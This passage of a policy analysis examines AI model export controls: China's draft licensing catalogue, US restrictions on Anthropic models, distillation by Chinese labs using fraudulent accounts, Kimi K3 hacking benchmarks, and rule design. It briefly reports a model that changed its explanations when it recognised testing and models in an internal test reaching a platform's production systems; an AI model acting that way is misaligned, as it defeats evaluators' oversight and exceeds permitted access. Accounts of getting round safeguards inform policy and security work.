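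A ten-day wait would matter little to a developer that had spent months training a model. The bigger change is that developers would need a license to publish a model, which the January 2025 US rule did not require. Officials could delay or block a release if they stopped granting licenses automatically. Colville thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, since open-source AI is an important part of the leadership's strategy, but that they have also gained leverage over those releases.

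As long as officials grant these licenses automatically, companies can easily get around the control on foreign clouds. If the Hangzhou company failed to get an ordinary license for the American provider, it could publish the weights, and the provider could download them. The company would give up the chance to sell exclusive access, but many Chinese developers already publish their weights. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the final rule.

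Open-source software other than models could also need a license. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that lets AI models answer faster and more cheaply. Colville argues that DeepInfer might qualify as controlled "inference acceleration" because it supports a model at the top of OpenRouter's rankings, though the draft is too vague to be sure.

### Registration starts at once

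Since October 16, the ministries have required exporters of any of the 40 technologies to register before a transfer, although the list is not yet final. The requirement also covers transfers that had already begun. It applies when a company sells ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use there, and when a foreign entity gains ownership or control of technology in China. The ministry can add other cases. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

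ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. The form covers who will receive the technology and what they will use it for. It also covers exports made without a contract, which could include open-source releases and code shared within a company.

The provision on foreign ownership recalls Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, an AI agent startup that had moved from Beijing to Singapore, for more than $2 billion. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, a South Korean commentary, says that Chinese authorities summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist in March 2026 and barred them from leaving the country. A security review later led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk interprets the draft to mean that a similar sale would now need an export license,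 even if the company moved its headquarters.

About a week after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權*, a report in a Chinese-language newspaper, adds that on October 23 MiniMax's shares rose nearly 17 percent and Zhipu's (Z.AI) rose more than 8 percent. These gains suggest that investors had feared a worse outcome.

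The public consultation closed on November 15. In an analysis posted five days later, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were still unsettled. No final list appears to have come out by early December.

### From TikTok's algorithm to the talks of 2026

Beijing had already used the catalogue to restrict exports of two AI technologies in August 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a guide for Chinese manufacturers, identifies them as interactive AI interfaces and personalized recommendations based on data analysis. The second restriction gave Beijing a say in any sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

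The entry's wording was broad enough to cover algorithms that many internet companies use. Yet Mondaq's earlier guide reported in 2025 that few companies had had license applications formally accepted for review. The entry seems to have mattered much more in one politically sensitive sale than in ordinary business, and the new entries for models could work the same way.

The talks behind the current draft began in June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) says the Commerce Ministry led closed-door discussions with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simply registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Financial Times reported the consultations on July 21, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that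 officials had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The October draft is milder than that because it does not restrict remote access. The talks began in the same month as the American order against Anthropic, but none of these accounts shows that the order caused them. However, Mythos's capabilities had worried Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries Reuters' reporting.

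### Security, competition or leverage

The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. The ministry says the revision is meant to keep AI under human control and stop hostile groups from obtaining tools that could attack infrastructure or government systems. It also says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the draft controls were "more than routine maintenance". He pointed out that AI, solar power and biotechnology are all industries where China has a growing advantage. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the controls as a response to Western governments' own "sovereignty requirements" on technology, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

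The Indian Express column *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing has left API access open, which preserves its leverage because API customers stay dependent on a Chinese provider. It also questions whether chip design or large computing clusters pose any risk of misuse, and concludes that the package, though labeled a safety measure, protects Chinese competitiveness.

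The entries suggest a mixture of motives. The prohibition on malicious-code tools fits the ministry's explanation well, but the top-ten condition does not, because a model's popularity or training efficiency is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Under the draft, a model could even need a license because it ranked among the ten best in the world for safety, which makes sense if the aim is to protect valuable technology. ChinaTalk notes that Xi Jinping treats the two aims as connected, having said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

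Later policy also points toward selling services abroad while keeping the technology in China. In late November, the Commerce Ministry and seven other government bodies issued a plan for trade in services, according to the Hong Kong outlet etnet. The plan promotes foreign sales of cloud computing and large-model services, and encourages AI companies to expand overseas provided they prevent technology leaks.

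### What users of Chinese models did

The draft took no service offline, so foreign users had much less to protest about than Anthropic's customers did in June. OhmyNews told South Korean readers that they could still use DeepSeek and Qwen. Published reactions came mainly from analysts, lawyers and investors, and no government is known to have asked Beijing for an exemption.

Gradient Flow had already advised businesses in July to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would be released worldwide with downloadable weights. It recommended keeping a backup provider and avoiding products that work with only one family of models. The Indian Express column described a similar problem for India, since both the United States and China now want to control the technology other countries use.

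Countries that cooperate with China may get easier terms. The Commerce Ministry promised extra help with technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and leads. The ministry has not explained what that help would be, and it did not ask members to adopt a matching control.

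## Whether a ban would hold: company restrictions, distillation and foreign substitutes

No government control on AI models has been in force long enough to show whether foreigners would get around it. The June order lasted 18 days, the January 2025 rule never took effect, and China's license requirement is still a draft. The closest test is the developers' own rules, which have barred users in whole countries for years. Anthropic has published figures on how many people evaded the restrictions.

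A ban could also fail without anyone breaking it, if foreign users could get an equally good model somewhere else.

### Country lists and the 50 percent rule

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries where customers may use their models. Neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Such lists did not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through its office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that Chinese companies were doing this and changed its terms. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company may not use its models, wherever it operates, if companies based in unsupported regions own more than half of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic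 bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls this the first public move by a major US AI company to block customers because of who owns them, and reports that the change could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

Anthropic's ownership test and the June order differ in whom they restrict. A Chinese engineer at a Dutch company passes the ownership test, but Anthropic needed a license to serve him under the June order. An American who works for a Chinese-owned company in Ohio fails the test, but the June order did not cover her, or her employer if it was incorporated in the United States.

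### What a developer can check

A payment card shows which country's bank issued it, but like an internet address, it doesn't reliably show the user's citizenship. A Brazilian student in Boston may have an American card. Where company registers are public and accurate, they can show who owns a business customer, but not who works there.

A passport shows citizenship but not permanent residence, so a developer that checked only passports would wrongly turn away a German with a green card. A passport check also misses people who use the model through another company's product. The developer could require such companies to check their own users, but the ban would then depend on how well they did so.

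Anthropic asks for identity documents selectively. It may require them when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale of access or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't comply. This is a sensible way to look for fraud, but it would not enforce a ban on all foreigners, because an honest Canadian customer shows no signs of abuse.

### The scale of unauthorized use

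The best figures on how well these restrictions work concern distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million prompt-and-reply exchanges with its models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories and gave figures for five of them.

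| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | — | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | — | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

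The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so comparing companies by them would be unfair. Public exposure in February did not stop the practice. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had reported for it in February.

Anthropic's counts may also be low. In a June letter, it told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges since April through almost 25,000 accounts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models*. The September total, for an overlapping period, was five times higher. Either the campaign grew very fast over the summer or Anthropic had missed much of it in June. Alibaba had no comment on the letter.

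These numbers come from one company, Anthropic, which has long lobbied for tighter controls on China, but the US government makes similar accusations. On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese firms and alleged that companies in China had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

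Unauthorized use goes beyond distillation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity by institutions tied to adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had military uses. In May it banned the accounts behind a platform that served some of these researchers, but the operator was back within days.

Restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models have held up better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the preview before it, which only approved organizations could use. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from the public model, Fable 5, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it gave up and turned to models it considered less well protected. In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to collect. The effect on other customers seems modest.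 Some developers had to update their software, and the filters could block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

Limiting a model to a short list of vetted users seems to keep out determined outsiders much better than banning countries from a public product. A country ban works best against people who obey it. A worldwide ban on foreigners would have stopped a hospital in Lyon from using Fable 5, while a laboratory willing to use thousands of fraudulent accounts would have kept trying to get access.

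### What the copying achieved

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It says observers wrongly treat this progress as proof that chip controls have failed. It adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too.

How much the Chinese companies gained is uncertain, because none of the published counts measures the effect on a finished model. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI model newsletter Interconnects, treats the benefit of copying any one model as short-lived. It suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually useful for teaching other models agent skills, but that alternatives would be nearly as good within months.

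Copied skills may also be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. That would make sense if Kimi K3 learned mostly from public models whose safeguards block dangerous questions about hacking. But Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

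### Kimi K3 against the closed models

A ban on Mythos 5 would protect very little if an open-weight model could do what Mythos 5 did. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and later published its weights. The British and American government testing bodies jointly tested its hacking abilities and posted their results on July 23.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) first tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, on any of the flaws. This result lets an attacker run any program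 on the victim's machine, and the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

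That single success means anyone with the hardware can now run a model that sometimes breaks into a small, badly defended network without human help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation was easier than a real attack, though, because nobody was defending the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Fable 5's customers get a much more restricted model, so the gap between Kimi K3 and what the public can use is smaller than the testers measured. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern with other tests. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of problems.

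Estimates of the lag in months are rougher. DeepSeek put its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier in its own technical report, as Lawfare notes. Britain's AISI found that the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk during 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Both sides have kept developing their models since the July tests. Anthropic alone has released two newer versions of Mythos, so Kimi K3's scores reflect the gap in the summer, not the present one.

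### What a cut-off ally could run

A European company that lost Fable 5 in June could use another American model, such as GPT-5.5. If Washington restricted every American frontier model, the company would have to choose among Chinese open-weight models, models from allied developers such as Mistral, and whatever its own country could train.

The Chinese models are the strongest foreign substitutes. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that they can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A customer who drafts contracts or writes ordinary software might therefore not lose much by switching to them, but a national cybersecurity agency looking for unknown flaws in its country's power grid would lose more.

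The weights are free to download, but running a large model takes a lot of hardware. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and processing prompts takes more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Few hospitals own that much hardware, so most would rent access from a cloud company, and if the company is American, the US government could restrict that service as well.

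Restrictions on foreign open-weight models are a realistic worry. In July, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration to protest. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defense of open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the dispute, advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and to own enough computers to run them.

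Governments that use Mistral's models don't depend on an American or Chinese model supplier, and a French agency can run them under French law. But the top fifty models in a Center for a New American Security ranking, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, are all American or Chinese. A British consortium is building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. India has backed Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and are already used in health care and education. These projects can meet local needs that American companies neglect, but none is a substitute for Mythos.

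### The price of training at home

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. A country that wanted to join them would need something like a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, which costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. Each frontier model is projected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. These figures are estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski collected, and they don't include a research staff that has built frontier models before, which is the hardest thing to buy.

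A rich country like Britain could probably train a model that would have counted as frontier in early 2025, provided nobody else needed its public AI computers. In a year, their total capacity grew from about 2 exaflops to 21, or 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at peak. If all of it could work on a single training run at 40 percent efficiency, the run would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the January 2025 US rule, in about four and a half months. Britain's main machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

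The European Union plans four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, fewer in total than the roughly 550,000 already at one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Europe would also import the chips. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the American think tank's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Much of the money spent on replacing American models therefore makes countries dependent on American hardware.

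Matching an older model costs much less than matching the newest one. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a training run that costs $800 million today would cost about $100 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. But if the leaders' costs kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, as they have since 2020, the leaders would by then be spending about twelve times as much as they do today. That growth may be slowing, but the gap would still be very large.

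Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should not try to train frontier models. They propose several layers of protection instead:

- guarantees of access, negotiated between governments;
- domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs, for less than $10 million each;
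- independent testing and a trained workforce, for tens of millions of dollars a year;
- computing facilities shared with neighboring countries;
- ordinary security work such as installing updates, which they think would protect a poor country more than any spending on models.

They also want important organizations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback and practice switching to it. The plan looks affordable for most of the countries that lost access in June. Its weak point is the first layer, because only a guarantee from Washington could keep the best models available. The other layers provide models that lag behind the best ones.

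### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

Supporters of a ban can accept nearly all of this and still defend a short one. Suppose an American company finishes a model on March 1 that can break into most company networks, and an open-weight model matches it on July 1. A ban gives defenders up to four months to find and repair the flaws before anyone can download the same ability. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the common objection that controls on copyable software are pointless. Even a restriction that eventually fails, they write, "fails slowly". They argue that locked-out countries suffer harm in the meantime, but the same reasoning applies equally well to a government that wants to delay an enemy.

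A ban that shuts out allied defenders wastes part of those four months. American banks and utilities could spend the time repairing their systems, but under such a ban a French utility would benefit only where it runs software that somebody else has already fixed. On July 1 it would face attackers with the new ability, having had no comparable tool to prepare with.

After July 1 the ban would protect little, but American companies would keep losing customers because of it. Some would presumably switch to Chinese providers, which could shorten the next American lead. Lawfare cites a Chinese technology blogger who said DeepSeek V4 handles only text because of shortages of computing power and cash. Foreign subscribers would help ease the cash shortage, though a hospital that downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines would help much less.

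The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies are slow to build replacements. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with Washington for decades. Galileo began offering services only in 2016, and most European phones still use GPS alongside it. AI customers can switch faster because they can download a substitute the same day.

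The case for a short ban is therefore much stronger for a model like Mythos 5 than for one like Fable 5. No open-weight model had matched the best closed ones at hacking when the testers compared them in July, and Anthropic could vet Mythos's users one by one. Most users of Fable 5 wanted help with ordinary work that Chinese models could already do.

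## How a standing rule could be drawn and whether allied law could match it

It would be hard to write a general rule that restricts Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, so any test of training compute, size or raw ability gives the same result for both. They differ only in their safeguards and customers. A standing rule therefore has to specify which models it covers, who may use them and with what safeguards, including for models that nobody has built yet.

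### Four hypothetical models

Suppose officials want to control any model that breaks into company networks better than software anyone can download. They give each model ten attempts at a simulated attack, like the one British and American testers used on Kimi K3. The best downloadable model succeeds four times. Officials then have to decide about four others:

- The general model is closed and American, with 2.5 trillion parameters and 3 × 10²⁶ training operations. It ranks second in the world and succeeds seven times.
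- The cyber model has only 40 billion parameters. A security company trained it on 5 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and it succeeds eight times.
- The modified model began as a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 5 × 10²⁵ training operations. A Texas company spent another 2 × 10²⁴ operations teaching it to hack and kept the result private. It succeeds six times.
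- Last year's leader is closed, with 2.2 trillion parameters and 1.5 × 10²⁶ training operations. It now ranks fourteenth and succeeds three times.

A good rule would cover general-purpose models, cyber models and modified models. It would exempt last year's leading model, because an attacker can download a better one.

| Test | General model | Cyber model | Modified model | Last year's leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
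| Named by officials | Covered once named | Missed until officials hear of it | Missed until officials hear of it | Covered until officials remove it |
| 10²⁶ training operations | Covered | Missed | Missed | Wrongly covered |
| 2 trillion parameters | Covered | Missed | Covered | Wrongly covered |
| World's top ten | Covered | Missed, unless specialist rankings count | Missed, because it is private | Free |
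| At least three successes in ten | Covered | Covered | Covered | Wrongly covered |
| More successes than the best downloadable model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Free |
| Dangerous functions only | Hacking answers covered | Almost everything covered | Hacking answers covered while the company runs it | Hacking answers wrongly covered |

### Names, sizes and ranks

Naming models, as Lutnick did in June, needs no threshold and takes effect immediately. But it works only for models officials know about, and a name can go out of date when the developer releases a new version. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to oversee frontier developers, would address new versions by extending an emergency order against a named model to anything made by changing its weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order would bind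 only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not cover a Chinese laboratory that distilled the model on its own.

The bill uses the same threshold as the January 2025 rule, 10²⁶ operations, which is about 80 times as many as the cyber model took. But the bill counts fine-tuning together with the original training. If the Chinese base model had taken 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, the Texas company's additional training would have brought the total above the threshold under the bill, while the January rule would have allowed the same modification.

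More strangely, Commerce could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The drafters seem to have worried that the threshold would catch ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it seems at least as likely to miss dangerous ones.

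Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a bill about emergency shutdowns, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system whose training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour and the chip runs at 40 percent of its peak, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations. On those assumptions, the cost test gives the same answers as the 10²⁶ test for all four models. The cost test also loosens as prices fall, because developers can buy more computing for the same money. The revenue condition would be a serious flaw in an export rule, because a new product has no sales from the previous year. On a literal reading, Fable 5 would have been exempt on June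 12.

China's proposed 2-trillion-parameter threshold catches the modified model only because the Texas company happened not to change the model's size. China's top-ten test has the advantage of freeing last year's leader from control without any official having to act, but it always covers ten models, whether two or twenty are dangerous.

### Testing for the dangerous ability

A capability test measures what officials care about, but ten attempts are too few. If the threshold were three successes in ten, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent would fall short about one time in six. With a hundred attempts, the chance that it would score below 30 percent is under 2 percent. The extra attempts are affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company at about £65, so a hundred would cost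 about £6,500.

Getting the model to do its best in a test is harder. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which, by its estimate, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. A few intrusions succeeded. The tools were simple and mostly open source, and the group's innovation was organizing many automated steps. Testing the model alone would miss much of what such a setup adds. Models may also behave differently when tested. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one OpenAI study, GPT-6 Astra began to recognize that it was being observed and changed its explanations.

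Any fixed pass mark also goes out of date quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many attack steps as the best one eighteen months earlier. Comparing each model with the best downloadable (open-weight) one solves this problem only if officials update the comparison often. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models trail the leading American ones by just over four months. If officials updated the comparison once a year, a model released the day after an update could stay under export controls for nearly eight months after an open-weight model had matched it.

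Controlling only dangerous functions would burden ordinary users least, but this relies on filters that anyone with the weights can remove, so the weights would need a separate control.

The best design probably has two steps. Large developers would know in advance, from a computing or cost threshold, that they must submit a model for testing, and the test result would decide whether the export control applied. Developers that train smaller models specifically for hacking would have to submit those too. That duty would cover the cyber model and the modified model, although officials would rely on the companies to disclose honestly that either existed.

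### Which users to keep out

The choice of users needs the same kind of test. A model's users might include an analyst at a hospital in Warsaw, a Russian intelligence officer who has set up a company in Toronto, an Indian engineer on the developer's safety team in San Francisco, and an American criminal in Ohio. Of these four, the officer and the criminal are dangerous.

| Rule | Warsaw analyst | Russian officer's Toronto company | Indian engineer | Ohio criminal |
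|---|---|---|---|---|
| No foreigners | Wrongly blocked | Blocked | Wrongly blocked | Missed |
| No users from named adversaries | Allowed | Missed if he hides his ownership | Allowed | Missed |
| January 2025 country tiers, applied to access | Wrongly blocked | Missed if he hides his ownership | Allowed as permanent staff | Missed |
| Vetted users only | Allowed after approval | Blocked if vetting finds him | Allowed if cleared | Blocked if vetting finds him |
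| Exception for allies with matching controls | Depends on Polish law | Depends on Canadian enforcement | Needs a separate exception | Missed |

The one clear advantage of banning all foreigners is that it would stop the officer's Canadian company. But he could register another company in Delaware, which would count as American. A ban on named adversaries would burden allies much less but would be much easier to evade. The espionage group, for instance, used Claude even though Anthropic did not offer it in China.

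Vetting is the only rule in the table that can catch criminals, and it suits a specialized product with a few hundred institutional customers. For a model with millions of users, vetting would take so long that it would amount to a ban. A standing rule could reasonably require vetting for users of an unfiltered model and leave the filtered version open to everyone except named adversaries.

A developer's foreign staff need a separate rule. A blanket exemption would let safety work continue, but it would also let any of those employees handle the weights. A narrower exemption could let an Indian engineer test and repair the model on the company's machines while requiring a license to copy the weights anywhere else. The theft risk comes from copying, and American employees can copy weights too, so the security rules for weights should apply to everyone.

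### Proposals for a more orderly control

Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, suggest that BIS use the 0Y521 series, a temporary classification for items that seem to need control but are not yet on the control list. BIS would identify the technical characteristics that concern it, then publish them so that every developer could tell whether its models were covered. A 0Y521 control lasts one year, and BIS can renew it twice. BIS used the series in 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images.

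A 0Y521 classification would fix two faults of the June order, its secrecy and its focus on one company. It would also force officials to reconsider within a year. But a 0Y521 item normally needs a license for every country except Canada, so BIS would have to write exceptions for other allies. The classification also can't settle whether remote use is an export.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the June letter to Lutnick from four members of Congress, asked for much the same clarity. It requested separate criteria for withdrawing the order, restoring public access and granting an individual license. It also asked who in the administration made those decisions, and whether Anthropic had learned the factual basis for the concern and had a chance to fix the problem. Another question was whether Commerce would invite public comment before imposing a general control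 on models. Although these questions concern one order, someone drafting a standing rule could use them as a checklist.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine which restrictions would survive in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. Even where the amendment applies, they expect judges to accept a requirement for government approval before release if the procedure protects the developer. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect clear authorization for decisions of great economic or political importance. Their main practical worry is that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The June order avoided that delay but left out nearly all the protections.

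Jay Obernolte, a Republican who signed the letter, introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan in July. The bill regulates developers, not exports, but its emergency power would let the Commerce Secretary do almost everything the June order did. The Secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The restriction could apply to "particular persons or categories of persons" and to particular channels of access. This would presumably cover foreigners using an API, and the government would not have to prove that a prompt from Munich was an export.

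The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, but could do so afterward if the danger were urgent enough. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding.

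These protections have limits. A provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, almost a month longer than the actual order did. Until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A claim of catastrophe would have been hard to support on the evidence Anthropic described, but a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any US official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another is-informed letter on those grounds. Commerce could still argue that it was acting for a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it.

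An emergency order could also depend on whether the developer had put specified safeguards in place, so it could restrict Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though they share the same weights. It could also cover a developer's internal use, which matters because an export rule would not cover some of the worst incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models in an internal test reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no foreign customer was involved.

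*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that had been proposed by early December: Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. It mentions no export or foreign-access provision in any of them. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A refusal would keep the model from both Americans and foreigners, and approval would not by itself protect foreign customers from a later export order.

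The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" and due process for developers. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The emergency power would begin almost at once, so for a year or more it might be the only part of the law that could affect a foreign user.

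Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the leaked text would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that outcome because it had lost two products to an improvised order.

### What European, British and Japanese law could cover

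No allied government appears to have an export control written for AI models or their weights, but allied laws contain most of what is needed to create one.

Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821), sending listed software or technology electronically outside the Union is an export, and so is making it available electronically to people there. If model weights were on the EU list, a Paris company would need permission to email them to Brazil or let a customer there download them. Remote use is less certain. "Making available" sounds broad, but European lawyers could argue over chatbots as American lawyers did in June.

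A file of model weights is also not obviously software or technology under the EU list, which defines software as a collection of programs and technology as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods. Drafters would do better to name weights directly, as BIS did in January 2025.

The common EU list mostly follows what governments agree in international groups such as Wassenaar. The Commission's September 2025 update added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment, but not model weights. Article 9 lets a member state act alone to require permission to export an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. Once the Commission publishes that national measure, Article 10 lets authorities elsewhere in the EU require permission for the same item if they tell the exporter that the item's intended use is a security concern. France could therefore control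 weights by itself and give Germany a legal basis for stopping a particular shipment.

Under Article 4, European authorities can also tell an exporter that it needs permission to export an unlisted item because the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, for countries under an arms embargo, to a military use. This power resembles an is-informed letter, and France could use it to stop a French developer from sending weights to a foreign missile program. It would be a poor basis for a worldwide ban because it covers only exports tied to a particular dangerous use.

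Two features of EU law would make a European control narrower than the June order. Most dual-use items move freely between member states, so a French license requirement would not normally stop weights from going to Warsaw. The regulation also has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. An Indian engineer could work with controlled weights in Paris without a license, although sending them to her in Bangalore would require one.

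Britain's Export Control Order 2008 covers electronic transfers as well as physical exports. Britain added quantum computers to the order's national control list in 2024, and ministers could add model weights the same way. Britain also has rules for unlisted items that may go to weapons programs or certain military users. A British control would need a definition and a list of destinations, but probably not a new act of Parliament, at least for weights.

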